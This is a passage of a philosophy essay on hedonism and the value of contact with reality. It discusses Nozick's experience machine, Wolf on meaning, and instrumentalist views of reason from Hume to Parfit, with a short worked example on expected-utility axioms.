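The word "matters" changes meaning halfway through the argument. If I say it matters to me whether it rains today, I mean that I have hopes about the weather. If I say philosophy is all that matters in life, I probably mean that nothing else makes a life good. The second line follows from the first only if "matters" has the weaker sense, and the third follows from the second only if it has the stronger one. Most people also care about wealth, but it doesn't follow that those who don't are making a mistake.

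Silverstein looks for an extra premise that would repair the argument. One candidate is that getting what we want makes our lives go well, but most of the critics who use the machine against hedonism reject that theory, because people often get what they most wanted and are no better off. Another is that the things nearly everyone wants for their own sake are at least a reliable sign of what is good. Silverstein answers this with an imagined case in which tobacco companies put a chemical in cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave them. People don't enjoy smoking or understand why they want to, yet they neglect everything else for it and refuse a cure when offered one. In this case, nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake even though it does them no good.

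The story does show that cravings are a poor guide to value. But the smokers can crave cigarettes without thinking there is anything *good* about them. The reader reflects on an imaginary case and judges that the smokers' lives are going badly, and Nozick asks only for this kind of reflection.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks that Nozick never meant to argue from what people want. Nozick wrote in the later book that connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it—that is why we desire it". On this reading he argues that plugging in would not be best for a person, that hedonism implies it would be, and that hedonism is therefore false. This is valid. The question "Would you plug in?" just helps readers to see that the first premise is true. (The hedonist Fred Feldman objects that the 1974 book discusses only what people want and never mentions their welfare,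 though he admits that the later book does mention value.)

Feldman also offers hedonists a way to deny that their view favours the machine. On his truth-adjusted hedonism, pleasure taken in something true adds more to a person's life than the same pleasure taken in something false. The scientist would then have a reason to refuse a pill that made her happy about a discovery she hadn't made. But a hedonist who accepts this concedes most of Nozick's point, since two lives that feel exactly alike could differ in how good they are.

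The premise that plugging in would not be best still needs support. Bramble thinks Nozick simply expected readers to find it obvious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most convincing version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to a great many people for its own sake, and the best explanation of this is that reality is valuable.

If several people in a building independently report a smell of gas, they could all be wrong, but a leak is the most likely explanation. A leak becomes less likely if they have all just read a frightening article about gas leaks. Similarly, anyone who rejects this argument needs another explanation of why people refuse the machine, one that would lead them to refuse even if contact with reality had no value.

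### Whether people refuse for practical reasons

People might reject the experience machine because they are afraid of it. The machine could break down, or its operators could turn out to be sadists. Nozick tells readers to ignore such risks. Rawlette (2010), the same Sharon Hewitt who holds that goodness is a felt quality, replies in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us* that intuitions don't always respond to stipulations. For example, a person can know that a spider has no venom and still not want to touch it. She recommends adding concrete details that make the practical worries irrelevant, and suggests that people may then dislike the machine less.

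Silverstein also defends hedonism, but he gives this objection little weight. He thinks most of us would still refuse the machine even if we could try it before committing and it added just enough pain to give the rest of the experience some flavour.

When people imagine the machine, they find it harder to set aside the fear of plugging in than the fear of a breakdown. Nozick was right that a few moments of distress are nothing compared to a lifetime of bliss. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who know they would benefit from seeing a dentist still don't go. They might likewise refuse the machine because they manage their concern for their own pleasure badly.

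The best way to remove both fears is to stop asking people what they would choose. Bramble asks instead whether plugging in would be best for someone else, perhaps a stranger, given that nothing goes wrong. We can even suppose that somebody plugs the stranger in while he is asleep, so that he makes no decision and feels no dread, and that the machine works perfectly until he dies. If this still doesn't seem the best thing that could have happened to him, it is hard to blame worries about the machine failing. Rawlette could answer that our revulsion affects how we judge the stranger's life, and it may. But she would need evidence of this, since the judgement no longer concerns a risk that anyone is taking.

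Rawlette has another argument that doesn't depend on fear. In the actual world, people may get the most pleasure by treating some things other than pleasure as ends in themselves. A hedonist could therefore approve of this, and would expect such people to find the machine repellent.

### Whether pleasure produced the refusal

Silverstein gives a psychological account of how this might happen, taken from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. They hold that a desire grows stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weaker when acting on it brings misery. For example, a student who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it comes, after enough enjoyment, to want to do it for its own sake, and would carry on for a while even if it stopped making her happy. Similarly, people have repeatedly found that being deceived leads to suffering, so they have come to want contact with reality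 for itself. They acquired this desire in a world where deception is almost never pleasant, and they still have it when they read about Nozick's machine, where deception would be delightful.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that people who turn down the more pleasant option are a counterexample to it. This objection isn't quite fair, because Silverstein claims that happiness *causes* our desires, not that it is what we desire, and he accepts that people want many other things for their own sake.

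If the psychology is right, people would refuse the machine whether or not hedonism were true, so their refusal is little evidence for or against it. He leaves the psychology for psychologists to assess, and says it need only be a large part of the explanation. But the less it explains, the more room there is for another account of why people value reality.

He then makes a bolder claim about why all our desires lead back to happiness. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that happiness is the only thing that makes a life good. This infers what is valuable from what moves people. He objected when Nozick appeared to make that kind of inference, and if it is allowable as an inference to the best explanation, Nozick can make it too. Natural selection also offers a more mundane explanation, much like Street's explanation of why we hate pain. Animals that enjoy useful things and repeat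 them tend to survive, whether or not pleasure has any value.

Bramble raises further problems for explanations of this kind, such as Roger Crisp's suggestion that early humans who valued honesty and accomplishment were harder to deceive and better at hunting. These explanations show why a person wants contact with reality, but not why it seems to her to be good for other people too. They also leave open which intuitions about well-being we can still trust, and a hedonist presumably needs some.

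Silverstein also suggests that we may be confusing different kinds of value. A life in the tank is unattractive, and it develops none of the abilities central to human nature. We might notice these faults and wrongly conclude that the life is bad for the person living it. James Griffin, one of the critics of hedonism he discusses, insists that he prefers reality because it would make a better life *for him*, but it is hard to see how Griffin could be sure of this.

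This is a reasonable defence of prudential hedonism. But what is best for the scientist doesn't settle what she should do. If a real discovery has value as an exercise of human powers, she may still have a good reason to make it.

### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan gives an example of a deceived life that doesn't involve an experience machine. A businessman dies content, believing that his wife and children love him, that his community respects him and that he has built a successful company. In fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him only so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours pretended to respect him because he gave to charity. His business partner has been stealing from the company, which will soon be bankrupt. Kagan uses the example to ask whether the man's life went as well as he thought.

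Most of the objections to the machine don't apply here. The case involves no technology that could fail, and the man has no strange choice to make. Unfaithful wives and dishonest partners are also ordinary, so the case avoids Silverstein's warning that we developed our intuitions for ordinary situations and can't rely on them in fantastic ones.

Readers may be angry with the people who deceived the businessman, and mistake their anger for a judgement about how well he fared. We can check this with a case that has no deceivers. Suppose a mathematician works on a theorem for thirty years and dies believing she has proved it, but her proof contains an honest mistake that nobody ever notices. She still seems to have missed something worth having, although this reaction is weaker than the one to the businessman, and anger may well explain the difference.

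A hedonist can also distinguish how well off a person is from how good that person's life is. Silverstein lists Kagan himself among the few contemporary defenders of hedonism, and Kagan has explored the idea that facts that never affect a person can still make that person's life go badly. On this view, the businessman would have been as well off as he felt, but his life would have been worse than he believed. The view is consistent, but if people can reasonably care about what their lives are like as well as how well off they are, it gives the scientist another reason to refuse the pill.

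### Reasons that come from meaning

Susan Wolf's account of meaning does not depend on showing that the scientist is better off for refusing. Wolf thinks that philosophers have divided reasons too neatly into self-interest and morality, and that much of what people care about fits neither. Her visit to her brother in hospital was one example. Another is her work, where she struggles over an article because she wants the argument to be sound and the writing to be clear. She calls such reasons "reasons of love", and says that a cellist drawn on by the beauty of the music acts on them too.

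Her evidence is that both of the usual explanations distort what such people are doing. Saying that the cellist practises for her own good makes her sound more selfish than she is, while saying that she practises for the good of the world makes her sound pompous. The explanation that she just feels like it leaves out her reasons. Metz (2017), in *Neutrality, Partiality, and Meaning in Life*, uses the example of a nurse who relieves her patients of pain and stench to separate meaning from happiness. She may not enjoy the work or want it to continue, but it gives her life meaning.

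Not every reason of love is a good one. Someone may give up her career and friends for a man who doesn't deserve her, or sign over a trust fund to a cult. People can also fail to see that something is valuable, as Tolstoy did when he for a time saw no value in his own novels.

Wolf suggests that people want meaning, as she understands it, because they tend to look at themselves from the outside and want to think well of what they see. In her account, they also want not to be alone, and someone who does a thing worth doing shares at least a value with others who could appreciate it. Neither a feeling nor the pill can satisfy these wishes, just as feeling that she has company doesn't stop a person from being alone. Wolf also counts adding to our knowledge of the world as valuable even when it makes nobody better off, so her view gives the scientist a reason to prefer the laboratory in the restricted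 case that Stock and Yudkowsky disagree about.

Wolf is more cautious about people who don't care about meaning. She describes the interests that meaning satisfies as "pervasive, even if not universal". She adds that someone may have such an interest without ever having put it into words, and may get a good deal from worthwhile projects without thinking about meaning. If someone really has no such interest, Wolf would say that his life lacks something good, because she thinks meaning belongs in a fully successful human life. But she doesn't argue that he has reasoned badly. She notes that some people's temperaments make it hard for them to love anything in the right way, and that nobody can find a thing engaging at will.

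She also admits that she has no satisfactory theory of what makes an activity worthwhile. A whole society can be wrong, so an activity's popularity doesn't show that it's worthwhile. If we appeal instead to what a perfectly sensitive and well-informed judge would value, we'd still want to know what the judge was detecting. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy. A hedonist may think this gives him the advantage, since he can at least say what he believes is valuable. But as Carlsmith's nihilist showed, he can't easily say why pleasure is *worth* having either, so both sides rely on judgements they can't yet explain.

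### Meaning in the pursuit of pleasure

So far the choice has been between pleasure and something more meaningful. Matheson (2022), in *Meaning in the Pursuit of Pleasure*, thinks that this contrast is too sharp. He understands meaning as the best sort of pursuit that human beings can adopt, which can take many forms and come in different amounts. He then argues:

1. If some ways of pursuing a thing are instances of the best sort of pursuit, then meaning can be found in pursuing it.
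2. Some ways of pursuing pleasure are instances of the best sort of pursuit.

It follows that the pursuit of pleasure can be meaningful. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Matheson supports with examples. A public defender spends her rare free days planning, cooking and savouring superb meals for herself. A woman becomes brilliant at giving parties and is glad her friends enjoy them, but gives them mainly for her own enjoyment. A shift worker who sleeps badly studies the science of sleep for months and invents aids that transform her life. Matheson finds as much to admire in these people as in many who pursue knowledge or art on a similar scale.

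He is probably right that they are not wasting their time. Wolf herself mentions baking an elaborate dessert as something worth doing, but she says she does it because of the value of the cake, her pride in her skill and her wish to share good food, whereas Matheson stipulates that the public defender cooks for pleasure.

Stock's pill can test whether this makes a difference. Here, it would give the public defender the taste of a better meal than she could ever cook and the satisfaction of having cooked it. If she wants only the pleasure, she should take the pill and give up cooking, but she would then lose the planning, skill and ingenuity that made her pursuit admirable. If she would rather cook, she wants something besides the pleasure. Matheson's examples give little support to someone who takes the pill, because they all involve doing something difficult and doing it well. He doesn't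 claim otherwise. He says that pursuing pleasure may be no easier a route to meaning than pursuing knowledge, and that his view doesn't support the theory that meaning is a kind of pleasure.

### Someone who sees nothing missing

Socrates described a shellfish-like life that fitted Protarchus's theory, and Protarchus discovered, without learning any new facts, that he didn't want it. Moore, Nozick and Kagan likewise describe cases in which the reader finds that he already makes a judgement inconsistent with hedonism.

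This is reasoning, and it can change people's minds, including those of people unmoved by the first example. A man who would happily get into the tank may care whether his wife really loves him, and he can then ask why her love has to be real if nothing else does. Such reasoning sometimes uncovers a desire that a person didn't know he had. Arpaly imagines David, who thinks that all he wants is to be rich, becomes rich and finds that something is missing. On her account, he had always wanted other things too, such as loving relationships, but hadn't pursued them because he was wrong about himself. He might have realized this earlier if he had thought about it carefully.

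But suppose another man has no desire for anything beyond pleasure for reflection to uncover. He would take the pill and enter the tank, and he thinks the businessman had a splendid life. He wouldn't mind if his own wife were deceiving him, as long as he never found out. He understands how the machine works, and he is not contradicting himself.

Nozick would say that he is missing something, because reality matters whether or not he wants it. Metz describes a similar view, that there are things people ought to want even if they don't. On that view, someone with a talent for chess and no liking for it might have reason to cultivate an interest. Arpaly disagrees. She thinks what makes a life meaningful *to* a person depends on what that person wants for its own sake, and wants enough to give up a good deal of pleasure for it. On her view, a man who wants nothing in that way isn't overlooking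 a source of meaning already open to him.

Even if Nozick is right, his examples won't persuade a man who sees nothing wrong with the tank, because they persuade only people who react to them. The inference to the best explanation might persuade him that a real discovery is worth wanting. He could treat other people's reactions as evidence that he is missing something, just as a colour-blind man can come to believe that two jumpers are different colours because everyone else tells him so.

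Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging into the experience machine would not be best for anyone, but he doubts very much that he himself wants contact with reality for its own sake.

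## The view that reason cannot choose final ends

An instrumentalist would say that the man who sees nothing wrong with Nozick's tank is not making a mistake. On this view, he can use reasoning to work out how to get what he wants, but reasoning can't show that he ought to want something else.

### Hume on reason and desire

The classic source for this view is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought that a "passion", his word for desires and emotions, could be unreasonable in only two ways. Someone may have it because she believes in something that doesn't exist, like a child who fears a monster under the bed. Or she may act on it in a way that won't work, because she is wrong about what causes what. He wrote that if she makes neither mistake, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

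Hume took reason to be the discovery of truth and falsehood. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thought a desire represents nothing. If a woman wants a cup of tea, her wanting it is not a claim about tea that could be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains why this may make Hume more radical than his followers. John Broome imagines a guest in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he must climb out of the window to do so, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. The guest has no false beliefs, so by Hume's standard he is not unreasonable. Many philosophers conclude that Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason, including reasoning about means. Modern instrumentalists usually keep his claim about ends but consider the guest irrational.

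A second argument for the view is about where ends come from:

1. A person can reason her way to a new end only by seeing that it serves an end she already has.
2. If she also reasoned her way to that earlier end, it must have served a still earlier one.
3. This can't go on for ever.
4. So she has some ends that she did not reach by reasoning.

In a later book, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and if you ask why, he says sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has no further answer. The argument also applies when a person's last reason is something other than avoiding pain. A scientist might say she is running an experiment to find out how a protein folds, and have no further reason for wanting to know.

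The first premise is the weak point. Chains of reasons for beliefs also have to end somewhere. A woman who believes that it is raining because she sees the rain has not inferred this from an earlier belief, but her belief is still a good response to the evidence. Perhaps hating pain is likewise a good response to what pain is like, even though it serves no further end. An instrumentalist can answer that beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires aren't. That may be right, but it repeats Hume's claim about representation, so the second argument depends on the first.

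### Fehige's version

In *Instrumentalism*, Christoph Fehige (2001) defends a modern form of the view and adds an account of what an end is. Roughly, something matters to a person if it would please her to picture it fully and vividly. A plumber mending a tap isn't thinking about his children, but he still cares about them because the thought of their being happy would please him. For Fehige, a person acts rationally when she does what she believes will best fulfil desires of this kind.

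Although this account ties desire to pleasure, it doesn't imply that people desire only pleasure. A man may like the thought of flowers growing on his grave. He wants the flowers themselves, though he knows he will never enjoy them. Fehige thinks that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so he denies that we would do sleeping people a favour by connecting them for life to a pleasure machine they would have refused. He also thinks you harm a dead writer if you throw out the manuscript she struggled to finish in her last months because she wanted people to read it.

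On this account, the scientist has good reason to refuse Stock's pill if the thought of making a real discovery pleases her more than the thought of feeling the joy without one. But Fehige would not tell her she ought to feel that way. He doesn't think a theory of rationality should rank stamp collectors above coin collectors, and he is equally tolerant of someone who has really set her heart on counting blades of grass.

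Fehige does allow one kind of reason for changing an end, namely that the change would lead to more fulfilled desires overall. For example, a man may do well to get over a woman who will never love him back. Fehige approves of the Stoic Epictetus's advice to want events to happen as they do happen.

This advice could lead back to the pill. Suppose the scientist could train herself, over some years, to care only about the joy. The pill would then give her everything she wanted, whereas a career in science might end in failure. Whether she has reason to start the training depends partly on whether her old wish for a real discovery still counts once she has lost it. Fehige assumes that past desires do count, but he says he does so for simplicity and that the truth may be more complicated. So his view is less neutral between the two lives than it first appears.

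Critics might also suspect Fehige of hiding some rationality inside his definition of an end. He discusses Henry Richardson's story of a politician who plans to win votes by being seen to help the homeless. When the politician properly pictures their condition, he is appalled and comes to want to help them whether or not he gets elected. Richardson says that deliberation has given the politician a new final end, while Fehige says that the politician has discovered what his ends were. Fehige asks in what sense you ever wanted a thing if simply understanding it makes you stop wanting it.

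Richardson and Fehige agree that the politician should help, but they would describe a converted hedonist differently. If a man who seemed to care only for pleasure pictured a life of research and came to want it, Richardson would say that he had reasoned his way to a new end, and Fehige would say that he had never cared only for pleasure. This makes Fehige's thesis hard to refute, because he can say that the person already had any end that careful thought seems to produce.

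### Two coherent agents

A proof that a preference for pleasure is inconsistent would not require us to decide first which ends are good. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk, does not help us find one. Suppose we score three possible lives for pleasure and achievement. Helen ranks them by pleasure alone, and Sam ranks them by the sum of the two scores.

| | Life A | Life B | Life C |
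|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Achievement | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Helen's score (pleasure) | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Sam's score (pleasure plus achievement) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

Helen prefers A to B, and Sam prefers B to A. The theory has four axioms, which apply to gambles between lives as well as to the lives themselves:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
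- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X when there is a fixed chance that she will get Z instead, whichever she picks.

If Helen and Sam each judge a gamble by its probability-weighted average score, both satisfy completeness and transitivity. This is because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

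Helen's and Sam's preferences both satisfy continuity. Helen ranks B between A and C, and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of A and a 4/7 chance of C has an average score of 5 for her, the same as B. Sam ranks A between B and C, and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of B and a 1/3 chance of C has an average score of 10 for him, the same as A.

To check independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether the life each of them chooses is replaced with C. Helen's average is 5.5 if she picks A and 3.5 if she picks B, so she still picks A. Sam's is 7 if he picks A and 8.5 if he picks B, so he still picks B. Adding the same chance of C to both options narrows the gap between their averages but never changes which is higher.

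So Helen's and Sam's preferences are both coherent. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not have coherent preferences. She might pay a little money for each swap and end up with the life she started with. Sam's score of 13 does not mean that he gets more out of life B than Helen gets out of life A, because the scores only describe each agent's own preferences.

Many coherent agents fall between Helen and Sam. Suppose someone multiplies achievement by a weight *w* before adding it to pleasure. Life A then scores 9 + *w*, and life B scores 5 + 8*w*, so she prefers B only if *w* is greater than 4/7. Helen's weight is 0 and Sam's is 1. An agent with a weight of 1/2 cares about achievement for its own sake and still chooses the more pleasant life. The axioms set no limits on *w* and would even allow an agent to rank lives by how *little* pleasure they contain. Writers on artificial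 intelligence extend this point to machines in the "orthogonality thesis", which says that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.

### Williams and the contented hedonist

Perhaps Helen is consistent but ignores a reason to choose life B. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams argues that she can have such a reason only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from something she already cares about. What she cares about may include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires, and it needn't be selfish.

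Sound deliberation corrects factual mistakes. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Deliberation can also do more than find means. People use it to fit several aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining an outcome in more detail may end their desire for it or lead them to want something new.

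Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason has to be something Owen could act on, so if he came to believe he had this one, the belief would have to move him. He would also have to reach that belief by thinking correctly, not because his relatives made a stirring speech. But correct thinking would have to start from a motive he already has, and none of Owen's motives leads to the army. If one did, he would have had a reason of the ordinary kind all along. Williams concludes that claims like the family's are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that it would be better if Owen joined.

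Now suppose Helen has no false beliefs about science, has imagined a scientist's life in detail, and still cares only about pleasure. On Williams's view, she has no reason to choose life B. Her friends may be right that she is shallow or selfish, but they can't also call her irrational. Williams similarly thinks that the egoist's problem is not typically irrationality.

It is hard to know how many people are like Helen. If a man says that he doesn't care about his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. We might likewise suspect that a professed hedonist cares about something besides pleasure, and Williams thinks we can seldom rule this out. He also denies that there is a sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. If a biography of Marie Curie made Helen long to discover something,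 there might be no fact about whether she had reasoned her way to that desire.

Williams argues from the premise that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. Fehige, who also bases reasons on desires, rejects this premise because he thinks of rationality as an ideal, and an ideal isn't refuted when people fail to live up to it. But if reasons needn't be able to move the people who have them, Owen's family could say that Owen has a reason he can't respond to. Fehige avoids this conclusion only because he has separate grounds for basing reasons on desires. Someone who finds those grounds unconvincing can accept his point about ideals and say that Helen has a reason she can't appreciate.

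### Whether the instrumental principle can stand alone

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that the instrumental principle, the requirement to take the means to our ends, can't hold unless there are also norms for adopting ends.

A student who means to finish her thesis, knows that she has to write today, and watches television instead seems to violate the instrumental principle. But if her end is whatever she most wants at the moment, then her end is watching television, and she is pursuing it effectively. The same would be true whatever she did, so she could never violate the principle, and it wouldn't require anything of her.

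The student's end must therefore be something other than her strongest present desire. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, similarly denies that we have to take the means to things we merely happen to desire. It isn't irrational to want an expensive car without intending to do the work that would pay for it, as many people do.

Korsgaard answers that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". The student has committed herself to the thesis, and the commitment is supposed to hold when she would rather watch television. But the commitment can have authority over her present desire only if she thinks that the thesis is good in some way and that she has a reason to finish it. If there were no standards for choosing ends, she could not say why she should write instead of watching television, and her failure to write would just be a change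 in what she was doing. On this argument, anyone who thinks she is irrational is already assuming that there are reasons for having ends.

This is a strong argument against treating ends as mere urges, but it is weaker if the instrumental principle requires only that ends and means fit together, because the student's intentions conflict whether or not the thesis is worth finishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that people can intend things in which they see nothing good. A man might resolve to post an insulting letter while believing it will do no good at all. If he knows that he needs a stamp and refuses to get one, he still seems to make a mistake about means.

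Korsgaard can ask why people should care whether their intentions fit together. She suggests that a person who always let timidity, idleness or depression stop her from pursuing her ends would never really will anything. Her desires would cause her movements, but she would not be an agent. Critics reply that this is only a reason not to let that happen too often. One evening of television doesn't threaten the student's existence as an agent, yet the instrumental principle is supposed to apply that evening too.

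Opponents of instrumentalism sometimes argue more simply that the requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to people whatever they desire. Instrumentalists therefore already accept one rule of reason that doesn't depend on desire, and it is hard to see why there couldn't be others. James Dreier answers that this rule is special. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, and adding more premises never helps. Dreier thinks that someone who refused to move from ends to means would be like the tortoise, and that nobody could give such a person a reason to do anything. This explains why we can't do without the rule, but it doesn't show that every reason has to come from a desire, just as needing some ability to draw inferences to learn anything doesn't mean that we can learn only about logic.

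Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, rejects the shared assumption that such a rule exists. He argues that people would have to be able to violate the rule, that it would also have to be reasonable to expect them to comply with it, and that no version, including Korsgaard's, meets both conditions. If he is right, a defender of desire-based reasons can do without the rule, and Korsgaard cannot base her argument on it.

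### Agony on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit's best-known objection doesn't depend on the instrumental principle. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. He has no superstitions about the day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

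On any day except Tuesday, his preferences can satisfy all four axioms. He adds up his future pains but leaves out those on Tuesdays, so agony of 10 on Tuesday counts for 0 and pain of 1 on Wednesday counts for 1. He has no false beliefs either, so Hume could not fault him. Yet he seems plainly irrational, because the name of the day is no reason to care less about agony.

Sharon Street replied in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She asks us to imagine the man's life in more detail and distinguishes two versions of it. In one, he changes his mind at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he chose on Monday. Street compares the stages of his life to people at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer. A theory based on desires can explain why this is a bad way to live if it counts a person's future desires, because on Tuesday he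 will badly want the pain to stop.

The other possibility is that he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either. He is then like the patients on morphine who say they still feel their pain but no longer care about it. It isn't clear that he is in agony at all, and if he isn't, it makes sense for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell urges a third interpretation, which he thinks Street has overlooked. One that causes her trouble is easy to construct. Suppose the man screams and suffers on Tuesday as anyone would, but still believes that Tuesday's suffering doesn't matter, and never regrets his choice. He really is in agony, and the stages of his life agree with each other. Street believes that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, so if his values are fully coherent, she has to say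 that he has no reason to avoid the agony. She accepts conclusions of this kind. She thinks such a person would be so unlike any human being that our confidence about him is misplaced, and that what matters to a person is contingent.

Her reply weakens Parfit's example, because much of our reaction probably comes from picturing an ordinary man who will be sorry on Tuesday. But most people who imagine the unrepentant man will still think he has some reason to move the operation to Wednesday. If they are right, some final preferences are irrational, and pure instrumentalism is false.

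### From irrational ends to the pill

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit says this view should be replaced by a value-based theory, on which facts about what is worth achieving give us reasons both to have an aim and to pursue it. He thinks the deepest disagreement with desire-based theories is about our reasons for having our desires, which those theories can't allow for. The two kinds of theory usually have similar practical implications, because most of what people want is in some way worth having. But people often prefer the less worthwhile of two things, and then the implications differ.

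Parfit also holds that, for someone who knows the relevant facts, the rational choice is the one she has most reason to make. Helen knows exactly what Stock's pill does, so if a real discovery is more worth having than the extra joy, she would be irrational to take the pill. If the joy is worth more, Yudkowsky would be irrational to refuse it. On a value-based theory, one of them could be wrong, but the theory does not settle which.

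The man who ignores Tuesdays is little help here, because he is a hedonist who doesn't care what he feels on one day of the week. If he started caring about Tuesdays, he would be an ordinary hedonist like Helen. His mistake is to treat two agonies differently when only their dates differ. Helen treats pleasure differently from achievement, and these do differ in a way that might matter, since a person has to feel a pleasure but may never hear of what she has achieved. Helen might still be wrong, but she isn't arbitrary in the way he is.

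Korsgaard's argument has a similar limit. If willing an end involves thinking it good, Helen easily meets that requirement, because she thinks pleasure is good and commits herself to getting it. To criticise her, a follower of Kant needs a norm that favours achievement in particular. Kant offered one when he discussed a comfortably off man who would rather enjoy himself than develop a useful talent. He argued that a rational being must want his abilities to develop, because they serve all sorts of possible purposes. That is a good reason for a young person who doesn't yet know what she will want, but a weaker one for Helen, who has a single purpose and a pill that achieves it. It also supports developing talent only because talent is useful, so it doesn't show that discovery is worth pursuing for its own sake.

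To show that reason *requires* refusing the pill, a critic has to show more than that Helen should care a little about achievement. In the example of the two lives, an agent who gives achievement half the weight of pleasure still chooses the more pleasant life. The critic would have to show that any weight below 4/7 is a mistake, and neither Korsgaard's argument nor Parfit's example provides any basis for setting the weight.

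## Whether a seeker of pleasure has reason to acquire other goals

Helen ranks lives by pleasure alone, and an instrumentalist does not object to that. But he may still be able to give her a reason to acquire other goals. If people who love their work or their friends for their own sake get more pleasure than people who aim at pleasure, Helen would get more pleasure by becoming like them. She would acquire new final ends as a means to the one she already has.

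### Pleasures that depend on wanting something else

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, gave the classic argument that a seeker of pleasure has reason to acquire other goals in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He distinguished self-love, a person's general desire to be happy, from "particular affections" for things like food, honour or the good of a friend. Butler argued that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food and not for stones. He concluded that happiness consists in satisfying particular affections. Someone with only self-love would therefore want happiness but have nothing to enjoy, just as a person can long to be rich without owning anything.

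If Butler were right, someone like Helen, who wants only pleasure, could never have any. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought this went too far, because he enjoyed many sights, sounds and smells without having wanted anything beforehand. Someone who walks past a bakery can enjoy the smell even if she wasn't hungry or thinking of bread.

But he agreed with Butler about what he called the pleasures of pursuit. Before a game starts, an ordinary player wants the excitement of the contest and doesn't care about winning. She won't get much of that excitement, though, unless she comes to want to win. As she plays, that desire grows, and winning becomes a keen pleasure.

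Sidgwick's other example resembles the choice between discovery and the pill. A man who finds his life dull takes up scientific work to have something to do. At first it bores him. After a while, as he expected, he begins to want the results, partly because his colleagues want them and partly because he has worked so hard for them. The work then becomes a pleasure. Sidgwick thought it would be a plain mistake to say that the man now wants the results for the sake of that pleasure, because his wanting them made the prospect of getting them pleasant.

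The desire for pleasure can get in the way of these other desires. Someone who keeps his mind on his own enjoyment while he studies, paints or does business never becomes eager enough to enjoy the activity fully. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. But a glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasures of eating still gets hungry, and Sidgwick added that the effect is scarcely visible in passive sensual pleasures. So the paradox gives Helen no reason to stop aiming at hot baths.

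### Checking whether one is happy

Attention can also spoil pleasure. Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* that he had wanted to reform the world since he was about fifteen, and had congratulated himself on resting his happiness on a goal he could never exhaust. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He kept working and even giving speeches out of habit, but for months nothing gave him pleasure.

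Mill began to recover when he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to take his place in the family. Mill wept, and was relieved that he could still feel something. Wordsworth's poems later helped him too. He never stopped believing that happiness was the purpose of life, but he warned, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." He decided that people become happy only by focusing on something else, such as the good of others or an art they pursue for its own sake.

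Mill's breakdown is weaker evidence for this theory than people often suppose. He already had the kind of goal that he would later recommend, and he broke down anyway. By his own account, he was unable to enjoy anything even before he questioned himself, so it isn't clear that the questioning destroyed his happiness. He blamed his education, which had trained him to analyse everything before his feelings were strong enough to survive it. He also carefully managed how the book presented his life. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* describes how Mill revised his draft to remove emotional language about his father, who had designed that education.

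Mill himself thought the theory was the best one only for people with at most a moderate capacity for enjoyment, though he believed that this was most people.

The two mechanisms call for different remedies. If Helen gets little pleasure because she wants nothing but pleasure, she needs new goals. But if the cause is that she keeps checking how she feels, she may only need to stop checking, and a good film might help her do that as well as a vocation would.

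### Experiments on pursuing happiness

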